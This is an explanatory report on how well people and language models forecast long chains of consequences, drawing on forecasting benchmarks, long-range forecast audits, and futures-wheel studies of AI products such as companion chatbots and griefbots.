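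The supply of senior engineers accumulates in the same way. It shrinks as long as more of them leave than juniors qualify to replace them. If firms cut junior hiring now and restored it in 2030, the shortage could keep worsening for years afterwards. Someone who assumes that supply tracks hiring would expect the recovery much too early, even if they were right about every causal link.

In a related mistake, people underestimate how likely a rare harm is over a long period. When psychologists tell people a contraceptive's yearly failure rate and ask for the chance of failure over several years of use, many answer well below the compounded probability, and some repeat the yearly rate.

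It is unclear how far the results of these games apply to companies and governments. Players in the beer game had just learned the rules and were not allowed to talk to each other, while a real manufacturer has planning software and staff who remember the last glut. On the other hand, the players knew exactly which links existed and how long each delivery took, and nobody knows that much about how a coding model affects education.

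### Language models as forecasters

Some tests of language models' causal reasoning supply a diagram of the causal links and all the relevant probabilities. A model can solve these problems by calculation, so even a perfect score would not show that it can identify which links exist in a real job market. Predicting events that have not yet happened is a better test of that ability, although the questions usually concern single events rather than chains of consequences.

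The best-known test of this kind is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs. The models answer before anyone knows the outcomes, so they cannot have learned the answers in training, as the research organisation Epoch AI points out. FRI compares them with superforecasters, generalists who forecast accurately in past tournaments. In 2024 the superforecasters were clearly ahead. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives their Brier score as 0.096, against 0.122 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was about as accurate as the median forecast from the general public.

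The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which often require judgment about one-off events. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

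Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast*, pointing out that the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and did little updating. The company had said in an earlier article, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, that the questions resolved by then leaned towards short horizons and subjects with plenty of data.

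A contest with a new human baseline produced a similar result, which weakens the complaint about the 2024 scores. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from the website Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). Professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Even so, four of the ten professionals in the 2026 contest beat every individual bot.

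The more serious problem for anyone assessing a new product is that ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price for each market question. *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous reanalysis (Dominus, 2026), compared 527 entries with the prices shown to entrants. After correction for the number of tests, 442 did worse than the price and none demonstrably did better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to showing an advantage.

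Dominus also compared FRI's baseline models with and without the market price, using a scale on which 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. They scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Copying the price would have scored about 71. These baseline models lack the search tools and other aids of the leading entries, which may do better without a price. Even so, a developer asking about the supply of engineers in 2036 will rarely find a market price to start from.

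### Extreme outcomes

Most forecasting tests use questions about whether something will cross a given threshold. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, also asked how large something would become, and found a class of problems on which more capable models did worse. They tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and ranked them by an index of general capability. For each forecast, a model estimated the five values that the outcome had a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% chance of staying below.

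One test used measles cases in American states from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine. The models received the first 12 weeks of 1,339 seasonal outbreaks as unlabelled numbers and had to forecast the following weeks. More capable models tended to be more accurate two weeks ahead, with a rank correlation of 0.64 between capability and accuracy. They tended to be less accurate twenty weeks ahead, when many outbreaks had peaked and declined, with a correlation of −0.41.

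The result depends on the scoring rule. A Brier score judges the probability of crossing one threshold, such as 100 cases. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold:

$$CRPS(F,y)=\int (F(z)-\mathbb{1}[z\geq y])^2\,dz$$

Here *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be no higher than *z*, *y* is the actual outcome, and the bracketed term is 1 when *z* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better.

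Suppose two models agree on the chance of more than 100 cases, but one gives 1,000 as the value with a 90% chance of not being exceeded and the other gives 20,000. Their Brier scores for the 100-case question are identical. The researchers also used a rule that scores each of the five values separately. For the 90% value, it charges 0.1 per case if the forecast was too high and 0.9 per case if it was too low:

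| 90% value | Penalty if 300 cases occur | Penalty if 15,000 cases occur |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 70 | 12,600 |
| 20,000 | 1,970 | 500 |

If these were the only two outcomes, the higher forecast would be better whenever the large outbreak had more than about a 14% chance. The more capable models raised their upper values in this way but hardly changed their lowest ones. Their forecasts came closer to the worst outbreaks but did worse in ordinary seasons, which were far more common.

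Merrill and colleagues then used artificial data to look for the cause. Accuracy fell with capability when an epidemic grew exponentially until an intervention ended it (−0.62), but rose with capability when growth was linear and then crashed (0.61). The decline in accuracy therefore came from the combination of accelerating growth and a break in the trend. Among four versions of Llama 3.1, both greater size and additional training to follow instructions made the errors worse.

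Telling the models what the numbers represented reversed the pattern for COVID-19 and weakened it for house prices, but made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models identified the crisis 46 times out of 48 when asked directly. When forecasting Brazilian prices for the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that currency reform might stabilise them, then continued "But following the trend..." and gave median forecasts about seven million times too high.

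The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because the trends were known to have broken, so those tests cannot show how often models fail like this in ordinary use. They did not select the measles data this way. CRPS also measures errors in the units of the outcome, so a few very large errors can dominate an average. That is appropriate for a hospital planning beds, but less so for someone who only needs to know whether cases will rise. Newer, more capable models may behave differently.

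These tests varied the forecast horizon but not the number of causal steps. They are still relevant to causal chains because early steps often involve rapid growth that may stop, such as the adoption of a new AI product. If a forecaster overestimates adoption a hundredfold, careful reasoning about the later effects on hiring and education will not correct the error.

### Conditional and causal questions

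Following a chain of consequences requires conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a shortage if junior hiring falls by a third. AI systems that match human forecasters on ordinary questions may not match them on conditional ones. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that FRI tested conditional questions about a year earlier and found that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them, apparently because they did not fully understand the task. The experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters. FRI is preparing a new benchmark.

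Models also give probabilities that contradict each other. Lee and colleagues describe tests of whether a model's answers to related questions obey the rules of probability, and many models fail. Breaking up the question can help here, as with the health survey. The winner of one Metaculus AI contest had its model estimate the chances of neighbouring possibilities too. If the question was whether the economy would first shrink in the autumn, the model also estimated the chances for summer and winter. This makes it harder to assign too high a probability to any one possibility.

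Even a coherent and accurate conditional forecast may not show whether one event causes another. For example, companies in financial trouble might both buy coding models and hire fewer juniors. A forecaster could then correctly predict less hiring at companies that adopt the models, even if the models had no effect on hiring. Alexander suggests that AI could address this by forecasting many combinations of circumstances and comparing cases that differ only in the supposed cause. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but feasible for a machine. No study has yet shown how well this works.

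FRI's researchers are testing causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game about building an empire. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on repeatedly to see the range of results. Alexander thinks the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting may be similar in the game and in the real world. But the game leaves out some of what makes society hard to predict. Its rules stay the same from one run to the next, and its players don't read the forecasts and change their behavior in response.

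## The record of long-range forecasts

Good evidence about long-range forecasts is scarce, because it takes 25 years to find out whether a 25-year forecast was right. Much of what exists comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who in the 1980s began collecting probability forecasts from specialists in world politics. Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* scored these forecasts, mostly on questions that resolved within five years. Specialists struggled to forecast their own fields more accurately than outsiders did, and to beat base rates on changes of leader, policy and economic conditions. Accuracy fell as the forecasts extended further ahead.

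Many readers took the book to show that forecasting beyond five years is futile, though it had almost no data on such forecasts. Tetlock also said there was no evidence that political or economic forecasters could predict anything ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious", in a remark quoted by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy.

### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

The project included a few longer-range questions as a sideline. Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 gave the probability that various events would happen within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024).

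Forty-two questions, 21 in each year, asked whether a country would declare itself a nuclear power and carry out at least one verifiable test. Another 40, put only to the 1997 group, asked about secessions and border changes, such as whether Quebec would leave Canada or the border between Russia and Ukraine would change. The researchers wanted subjects that change slowly, but they left out questions with obvious answers, such as whether Iceland would build a nuclear weapon. Within 25 years, 5 of the 42 nuclear questions and 9 of the 40 border questions had resolved as "yes". The five nuclear cases involved only three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists and India was on one.

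The researchers counted people as experts if the subject was a substantial part of their professional work. That gave them 4 nuclear experts in 1988, 11 in 1997, and 9 experts on borders. The others were well-educated generalists. The table compares both groups' Brier scores with those of an imaginary forecaster who knew how many of the events would happen but not which ones. This is a demanding baseline, because nobody knew that number at the time.

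| Questions | Horizon | Events that happened | Base-rate score | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear | 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear | 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders | 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

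Across all three horizons, the nuclear experts had an average error of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the non-experts. On borders, the experts did slightly worse than the non-experts, at 0.097 to 0.092, but the difference could easily be chance. Error grew by about 0.005 a year on border questions, 2.5 times as fast as the roughly 0.002 a year on nuclear questions.

Some of that growth has nothing to do with the forecasters. More borders change in 25 years than in five, and an event with a 23% base rate is harder to call than one with a 10% base rate. Even the imaginary forecaster's score on borders nearly doubled. Measuring skill against that baseline allows for this. On borders, skill was about a third at five and ten years but only about a tenth at 25. The nuclear experts' skill was still about a half at 25 years. (These figures come from rounded scores, so they are approximate.)

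The nuclear experts did better mainly because they more reliably distinguished the countries that would go nuclear from those that would not. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that did not, while the non-experts gave 52% and 13%. The experts also raised fewer false alarms. Of the events they rated more than 50% likely, 23% did not happen, compared with 45% for non-experts.

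One forecaster said in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that answering a few questions would reproduce most of the experts' judgments: whether a state has an active weapons programme, whether it feels its existence is threatened, and whether allies or sanctions could dissuade it. They know of no equally dependable principles for predicting when borders will change.

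The researchers acknowledge the study's weaknesses. The samples were small, and the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points and were told to round down to zero when a probability was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of the judgments were zero, so we learn little about how well people distinguish a 1% risk from a 4% one. The researchers also concede that they favored the forecasters by "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

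The comparison between experts and others depends heavily on the one course history took. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave an average probability of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the others gave 13%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. If someone had, the experts' score on the nuclear-war questions would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73 (lower is better), and the same forecasts would now look like evidence against expertise.

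Averaging people's forecasts helped at every horizon, and most at 25 years. It is an easy improvement over asking a single specialist about the distant future.

### Why most old forecasts cannot be scored

These 82 questions are weak evidence for any general conclusion, but many other old forecasts exist. In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the record for Open Philanthropy, hoping to learn how much the foundation should rely on forecasts of ten years or more. His main finding was that the foundation could learn very little from the old forecasts.

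Many long-range forecasts are too vague to judge right or wrong. A 1964 study predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked, and was too high. Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check if nobody kept the right statistics. One report predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the available sources did not cover that year, and it was unclear what counted as a city.

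Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so their calibration can't be checked. Nobody recorded what an ordinary educated person would have predicted at the time, or what extrapolating the existing trend would have given, so there is usually no baseline for measuring skill.

Muehlhauser also doubted that forecasters had much reason to try hard, since even the most prominent studies seem to have included no plan to check their results. When one method did beat another, the studies' designs seldom made it possible to tell why. The forecasts were also often about subjects unlike those a grant-maker cares about. The superforecasters' record is also limited as evidence about long-range forecasting, because most questions in the Good Judgment Project, where they became known, resolved within one to six months.

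An assessor writing about a coding model today could avoid most of these problems with little effort by giving a probability that a named official statistic will fall below a stated level by a stated date. That forecast will be easy to score in 2036, unlike "Junior hiring may be affected," which will be impossible to score.

### Audits of technology forecasts

Researchers who have graded old forecasts report hit rates from 14% to 89%, and much of that range comes from how they defined a hit.

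*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes an audit of a 1967 book in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002, Richard Albright had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" through "Not Yet" to "What?", and counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay". About 45% passed. Widespread business use of computers was among the best rated and human hibernation among the worst.

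Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates. If they meant that 90% or more of the innovations would arrive by 2000, they were extremely overconfident. Muehlhauser thinks they did mean that, but says the wording leaves some doubt. Whether 45% is impressive or poor also depends on how hard the innovations were to predict, and there is no baseline for judging that.

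Military technology forecasts seem to have done much better. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) took 81 forecasts for 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a thriller by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded them. They gave a forecast full marks if anyone in the developed world had built and tested a working system, offered it for sale, or put it into use, even experimentally. They gave partial marks to partly correct forecasts.

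Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, put the accuracy of the forecasts at 76% or better, "depending on how an accurate forecast is defined". The average mark was 76%. The success rate is 81% if forecasts with at least half marks count as successes, and 73% if they need more than half marks. It is 89% if a forecast only has to name a field where research has advanced and continues.

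Several of Kott and Perconti's choices make the 76% figure hard to interpret. They dropped forecasts that were too vague to assess, which is unavoidable but probably removes some of the worst. They also deleted the forecasters' caveats, so "possible if research goes well" became "will be available". Their list includes one forecast that aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft and another that no laser weapons would be available on ground or air platforms, and a general who read both in the 1990s would not have known which to believe. Most seriously, as they acknowledge, they did not count technologies that arrived but that nobody on their list had predicted, so a forecaster could get a perfect score and still miss the most important weapon of the period.

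Their comparison between types of technology is more informative, because the same rules applied to both. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 87% accuracy, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 65%. Albright had found a similar gap, with about 80% accuracy for computers and communications and less than 50% for everything else. He suggested that the gap arose because computing costs were already falling steadily in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend.

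*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), which Muehlhauser commissioned, is the largest of these audits. It collected 761 checkable forecasts from 16 reports on subjects such as population, energy, technology and the economy, and could establish the outcomes of 435. Most of these counted as correct only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be three years early or late.

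With 12 extreme cases removed, the success rate was 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for those of 11 to 20 years, and 37% for longer ones. These similar rates do not mean that the dates were equally accurate, because the 30% margin allows a larger error in years at longer horizons. An earlier study by Fye, Mullins and others applied the same margin to technology forecasts and found that success fell from 38% or 39% within ten years to 14% beyond. In the later study, technology forecasts of ten years or more succeeded 37% of the time. Both figures are for technology forecasts judged by nearly the same rule, so the result seems to depend heavily on which reports the researchers chose.

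The same problem affects Mullins's comparison of methods. Forecasts that extrapolated numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, and those based on asking experts only 16%. However, half the successful trend forecasts came from one NASA report, and nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND Corporation study. This makes it hard to tell how much of the gap is due to the methods and how much to those two documents.

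Expert forecasts scored slightly below the 21% success rate expected from uninformed guessing, although Mullins also concluded that every method beat guessing. The statistical test could show only that a method was clearly worse than guessing, so a method that wasn't clearly worse could still be no better. The other methods with large samples scored well above 21%, though Muehlhauser finds that figure unconvincing as a baseline.

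### When longer forecasts score better

On some forecasting websites, people appear to predict distant events better than near ones. The clearest case is PredictionBook, where hobbyists record their predictions. Among some 47,500 forecasts there, those made less than a year ahead had an average Brier score of 0.162, while those made more than five years ahead averaged 0.140 (lower is better).

The most likely reason is that people ask different questions about the distant future. A typical short-range question might be who will win a close election next month, and a typical long-range one whether a stable monarchy will become a republic within ten years. A forecaster who knows only that each candidate has a 50% chance scores 0.25. If such monarchies fall 5% of the time, a forecaster who knows only that rate averages about 0.05. The second forecaster gets the better, lower score, though neither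 has any skill beyond knowing the base rate.

A mixture of easy and hard questions can even hide a real decline in accuracy. Suppose forecasters score 0.06 on easy questions one year ahead and 0.09 five years ahead, and 0.18 and 0.23 on hard ones, where lower is better. They get worse with distance on both kinds. But if 80% of the one-year questions are hard and 80% of the five-year questions are easy, the average scores are 0.156 for one year and 0.118 for five, so the five-year forecasts look more accurate. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

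Comparing early and late forecasts on the same question removes most of this effect. In that comparison, earlier forecasts do slightly worse on both PredictionBook and Metaculus, as one would expect.

The record from young forecasting websites is also biased. A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can usually be resolved early only if the thing happens. The long-range questions resolved so far therefore include too many surprises and too few non-events, and this bias will go away only as the deadlines pass.

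The choice of questions affects every record in this section. The small study of nuclear and border questions at least used the same questions at all three horizons, which is a good reason to give it more weight than much larger collections.

### Limits on predicting social outcomes

A weak record might mean only that forecasters lacked data or good methods. Researchers have tested how much better forecasters could do by giving many teams the same rich data and measuring the best result.

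In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American children and their families when the child was 15, including school grades, material hardship, eviction and a parent losing a job. The teams had thousands of pieces of information about each family, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The organisers withheld the outcomes for some families and tested every model on them.

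Even the best models did poorly. On a scale where 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 is perfect, they scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well. For yes-or-no outcomes, this scale is the same as Brier skill. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, a paper on measuring predictive accuracy, notes that 21% of the families in the training data had experienced a layoff but only 6% an eviction, which makes the scores for those two outcomes hard to compare.

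Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the study to learn why prediction had failed (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). They believe the sources of unpredictability they found may apply broadly. If so, a longer questionnaire or a more complex algorithm will not necessarily solve the problem.

Martin and colleagues reached a similar result in 2016 for cascades on Twitter, in which one person posts a link, others repost it, and their followers repost it again. The researchers tried to predict a cascade's size from the content, the user and the user's past success. Even with a very large dataset, their best models explained less than half the variation in size.

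They then simulated a similar network in which they controlled everything, to see whether more information would have helped. Near-perfect prediction was possible in principle, but only if all the posts were about equally appealing and the forecaster knew exactly how appealing they were. Small errors in judging a post's appeal considerably lowered the best achievable accuracy. A developer launching a product is in a worse position, because products differ widely in appeal and nobody knows their appeal precisely in advance.

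Both results show how well particular people did with particular data, and later models may do better. Both also concern individual cases, which are harder to predict than totals. An insurer can estimate fairly well how many houses will burn down next year, but not which ones. Similarly, the number of junior programmers hired across a country may be fairly predictable even if one firm's decision is not. But a national shortage of senior engineers is a single case, so it may be harder to predict than such totals.

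### Years without links

All these studies record how many years ahead people were forecasting, but not how many causal steps separated the starting point from the outcome, so they offer only indirect evidence about causal order.

The number of years a forecast looks ahead is a poor guide to its accuracy on its own. Over the same 25 years, forecasters retained much more skill on questions about nuclear weapons than on questions about borders. Among forecasts looking at least ten years ahead in Mullins's audit, 41% of population forecasts succeeded, compared with 18% of economic ones. Limiting an assessment to the next five years would therefore exclude some of the more predictable effects and keep some of the least predictable.

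These differences are hard to explain by causal order, because the number of steps leading to an event depends on how finely one divides the story. A government's decision to test a bomb may seem to involve fewer steps than a secession only because its story has been divided less finely.

The technology audits help even less with long chains, because they mostly stop before the first social effect. Kott and Perconti deliberately asked whether a weapon worked, not whether armies had adopted it, since adoption also depends on politics and on whether a war breaks out. Their sources had also predicted how armies would fight in 2020, and they thought many of those forecasts remarkably good but did not score them. Their 76% hit rate therefore covers only whether a technology existed. The equivalent for the coding chain would be a forecast that models will be able to repair software, with no prediction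 about junior hiring.

The TechCast project went one link further down the chain and forecast when technologies would reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. According to Kott and Perconti, its reported errors at a ten-year horizon were around one to three years. That is encouraging for forecasts of first-order effects, but effects on wages or software quality come much further down the chain than adoption.

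To separate the effect of more causal steps from the effect of more years, researchers would have to hold one of them fixed. They could ask the same people, on the same day, to forecast four things for 2035: how many firms use coding models, how many junior engineers those firms hire, how many experienced engineers there are, and what the experienced engineers earn. They would score each answer against its own baseline. Since all four forecasts would cover the same length of time, the time horizon could not explain a drop in skill from one question to the next.

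Even then, pay might be harder to forecast than adoption regardless of its place in the chain. The researchers could check by telling some of the forecasters the true number of experienced engineers before asking about pay. If those forecasters did much better than the others, errors had built up over the earlier links, but if they did no better, pay itself was hard to forecast.

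## Consequence mapping: what tests of the futures wheel show

People assessing a new technology usually start with many branches of consequences rather than a single chain, and consequence mapping is a way to draw them. A group brainstorms the effects of something new, then the effects of those effects. The best-known form is the futures wheel, which the futurist Jerome Glenn invented in 1971 as a graduate student in education. It needs only pen and paper, and both corporate planners and schoolteachers use it. Researchers have recently tested it on AI products, with both people and language models supplying the consequences.

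### How the wheel works

A facilitator writes a trend, event or product in the middle of a sheet and asks the group what might happen next. The answers form the first ring. The group asks the same question about each answer to get a second ring, then about each of those answers to get a third. In *The Futures Wheel*, Glenn (2021) has the facilitator tell the group to forget the item in the middle before starting the second ring. Participants therefore think about one link at a time, and nobody has to ask whether an effect in the outer ring still has much to do with the item in the middle.

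Another guide titled *The Futures Wheel*, by the Forest Service social scientist Bengston, recommends groups of four to six people with varied backgrounds. It advises them to finish each ring before starting the next, because following one branch to its end encourages linear thinking.

Here is a small wheel for a companion chatbot, a program that offers conversation and emotional support at any hour. Three of the outer entries are adapted from risks listed by language models in the study by Fröhling and colleagues, and the rest of the wheel is invented.

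| First ring | Second ring | Third ring |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely people confide in the chatbot every night | They see less of their friends | Social skills weaken across the population |
| Shy people practise conversation with it | They see more of their friends | Fewer people need counselling |
| People take their worries to it instead of a counsellor | Fewer students train as counsellors | Professional help becomes scarce in a crisis |
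| The company stores intimate conversations | Hackers steal some of them | People stop trusting digital mental health services |

The first two rows contradict each other, and the wheel includes both. Glenn thinks such contradictions may be a strength. A wheel drawn for the US National Security Agency, about its growing dependence on software, included both "more control" and "less control", which drew attention to how differently managers might react. Such a pair is useful in a planning meeting but worthless as a forecast, because one entry or the other will look right almost whatever happens.

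Groups usually stop at the third ring. Bengston thinks anything further out is too tenuous, and the work also grows quickly. With about five branches from each entry, the third ring has 125 entries and a fourth would have 625. One wheel, about northern American forests growing uniformly old, had 5 entries in the first ring, 26 in the second and 122 in the third. The European Commission's *Futures Wheel*, a workshop guide, makes even the third ring optional. Groups using it spend up to half an hour on each ring and carry forward only the two most interesting effects in each of five categories, such as economic or environmental. These reasons are sensible, but none is based on measurements of how accurate each ring turned out to be.

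The European Commission also recommends the third ring for exploring long-term consequences, but third-order effects can arrive within months, as the rise in memory prices did.

### Branches without probabilities

A line on the wheel means that somebody thought one thing could lead to another, but it doesn't show how likely that is. Suppose a wheel has 125 outer entries, each three links from the center, and every link has a 50% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held. Each outer entry then has a 12.5% chance of coming about by its own route, and we should expect about 16 of the 125 to do so. If every link has an 80% chance, we should expect 64, but the wheel would look the same on paper.

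Glenn acknowledges that the wheel can blur both the timing and the probability of consequences, and can make a group think it has found causes when it has found only correlations. Some users try to filter the entries. One futurist, Peter Wagschal, admits an effect only if everyone in the group finds it plausible. Bengston would rather let in even remote possibilities and sort them afterwards, and describes a commercial version, the Implications Wheel, in which groups score each entry for likelihood and desirability. (Cross-impact analysis goes further and puts probabilities on the links themselves.)

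### Wheels filled in by language models

Fröhling and colleagues tested the futures wheel on four AI products at different stages of development. A companion chatbot was already in wide use, and a soft toy that answers children's science questions was available for pre-order. A "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative was in small trials. A "death app" to match people seeking assisted dying with providers existed only as a concept shown in an art exhibition.

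Six copies of the language model GPT-4.1 mini filled in each wheel separately. The researchers gave each copy, or agent, a one-word attitude to AI, ranging from "alarmed" to "enthusiastic". In a pilot without these attitudes, over 90% of the outermost consequences were risks, so the balance of good and bad consequences on the finished wheel depended heavily on the instructions.

The team ran 30 wheels for each product, and the totals of 86 to 110 consequences and 27 to 47 distinct risks are averages per wheel. Pooling more wheels kept adding new risks until about the twentieth, when the total began to level off. This shows that the model was generating fewer new risks, but it doesn't show that the list was complete. The researchers sorted the final lists into six categories and found no environmental risks for any of the four products.

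For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople filled in wheels online, and 36 of the 84 could ask an AI for suggestions. Each group had about six people for each product. Everyone worked alone, so the study provides little evidence about the group discussion that Glenn and Bengston consider central to the method.

The researchers then asked 170 other experts to rate the risks the agents had identified and 120 more to rate those people had identified, without telling either group where the risks came from. They also interviewed seven specialists, whom they call domain leaders, in fields such as children's technology, digital mourning and palliative care.

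### Which risks counted as systemic

A systemic risk is a risk of wide harm that spreads beyond individual users to institutions or society. Expert raters classified 93% of the agents' risks as systemic. That figure seems to count each risk once, by its overall verdict. In the detailed results for the toy, griefbot and death app, 78% to 86% of individual ratings were "systemic". The domain leaders accepted fewer, about 75% on average, with individual leaders ranging from 53% to 92%.

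With AI help, 24% to 63% of the risks people listed were systemic. One passage in the paper gives 43% as the lower end, for the griefbot, but the published lists support 24% (8 of the experts' 33 risks and 8 of the laypeople's 33). Without AI help, the share ranged from 12% to 50%, except in one group of experts, where it was 100%. That group's result is uncertain because the paper gives a count of seven risks for it but lists eleven.

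AI suggestions seem to have helped the experts more than the laypeople. Experts who had the suggestions named more systemic risks for all three products tested this way, while laypeople who had them named fewer for the toy and the death app. The groups were so small that this difference could be due to chance.

The agents produced a high share of systemic consequences partly because of their instructions. In the third and last round, the researchers defined a systemic consequence and told the agents to list several. A fourth round seemed redundant in a pilot because the agents had always reached systemic consequences by the third. Since they had been told to do so, this is poor evidence that three causal steps are enough to get from a product to society.

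Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, reached the opposite conclusion about whether people or AI think more broadly. In their workshops, people raised more systemic and longer-term risks than the AI, whose risks mostly concerned what the model could or couldn't do. This comparison was an impression from reading the material, not a scored result. The AI tool also had a different job in these workshops, offering hints and refining ideas for teams acting as the product's developers. Together, the two studies suggest that instructions matter at least as much as whether a person or a machine answers.

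### High likelihood for an app that did not exist

Fröhling and colleagues asked raters how plausible, likely and severe each risk seemed. Nobody checked whether any had come true, although companion chatbots were already common enough to make some checking possible.

The paper's summary says that raters judged experts' risks more likely than the agents', and its main text says that human risks in general seemed more likely and more severe. The detailed ratings, which combine the experts' risks with the laypeople's, don't bear this out. These are the average likelihoods on a scale from 1 to 5:

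| Product | Agents | People alone | People with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI toy | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.46 |
| Griefbot | 3.71 | 3.12 | 3.75 |
| Death app | 3.79 | 3.81 | 3.69 |

The agents' risks scored about as high as the people's on likelihood, or higher, and had higher average severity in all six comparisons. In the text, the people's risks are described as much less novel, with scores between 1 and 2.3, but the detailed scores are between 2.75 and 3.11, close to the agents'. These differences are a poor basis for choosing between people and machines.

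On average, raters judged the death app's risks to be as likely as those of a toy that parents could already order, even though the app's risks include a worldwide collapse of trust in AI health services. Perhaps they assumed the app would launch. The question, "How likely is the risk to happen?", does not make clear whether they should. If the app has a 20% chance of coming into use, and a harm then has a 70% chance, the chance of the harm by that route is 14%. An assessment that reports only the 70% omits the chance that the app comes into use.

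The wording may also have raised the scores. The researchers told the agents to write every consequence "as a present certainty, not as a future possibility", and each rating card showed a risk together with a further impact. Causal stories like these led Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters to overestimate the likelihood of a chain of events. The study did not test more tentative wording, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

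### What specialists added and what they doubted

The seven domain leaders found the agents' lists broad, and several liked not having to start from a blank page. They still added 19 risks, with six each for the toy and the griefbot and seven for the death app. Many drew on the leaders' knowledge of how people live. A child might tell only the toy about abuse, so that no school or police officer hears of it. Children might grieve when a company discontinues a toy they love. One leader thought griefbots might take over the arrangement of funerals, and another expected a grey market in drugs to form around the death app. The leaders also added the environmental burden of mass-producing and discarding AI toys, which the agents had missed.

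Their doubts were mostly about causation. One leader asked whether "a collapse of social cohesion" could be traced to griefbots. Another thought it "a stretch" to blame this kind of company for suicide rates. A third said that data breaches happen with any AI and were not specific to this product. These objections apply mainly to the outer ring, where an effect has many possible causes and the product may make it only slightly more likely.

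One leader dismissed a predicted decline in children's social skills because "life will find a way and there will be a contra movement". This argument relies on stabilising feedback and may be right, but the leader offered no more evidence for the counter-movement than the agents had for the decline.

### Other tests of the wheel and its relatives

Govers and colleagues found some evidence that structured methods help. In ten workshops, 54 people assessed either a companion chatbot or an AI for allocating kidney transplants. Some teams used the futures wheel and others used empathy mapping, in which participants imagine what a particular person affected by the product would see, think and feel. In the chatbot workshops, a third set of teams brainstormed freely. The structured methods did clearly better, so the researchers dropped free brainstorming from the kidney workshops.

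AI assistance also improved the teams' results for the chatbot. Teams with AI listed 96 risks, compared with 80 for teams without it, and raters found their risks more plausible (3.86 against 3.56 out of 5). For the kidney system, teams with AI listed 46 risks and teams without it listed 42, with almost no difference in plausibility. The researchers suggest that current AI may add less on subjects that require deep expertise.

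The assisted chatbot teams also finished less anxious and more willing to use the chatbot or recommend it to a friend (2.74 out of 5, compared with 1.97), although the chatbot itself had not changed. Their longer list of risks and mitigations may have reassured them, and a developer who runs such a workshop should be wary of treating that feeling as evidence of safety. One participant noticed that the team became less critical of the AI's suggestions when time was short.

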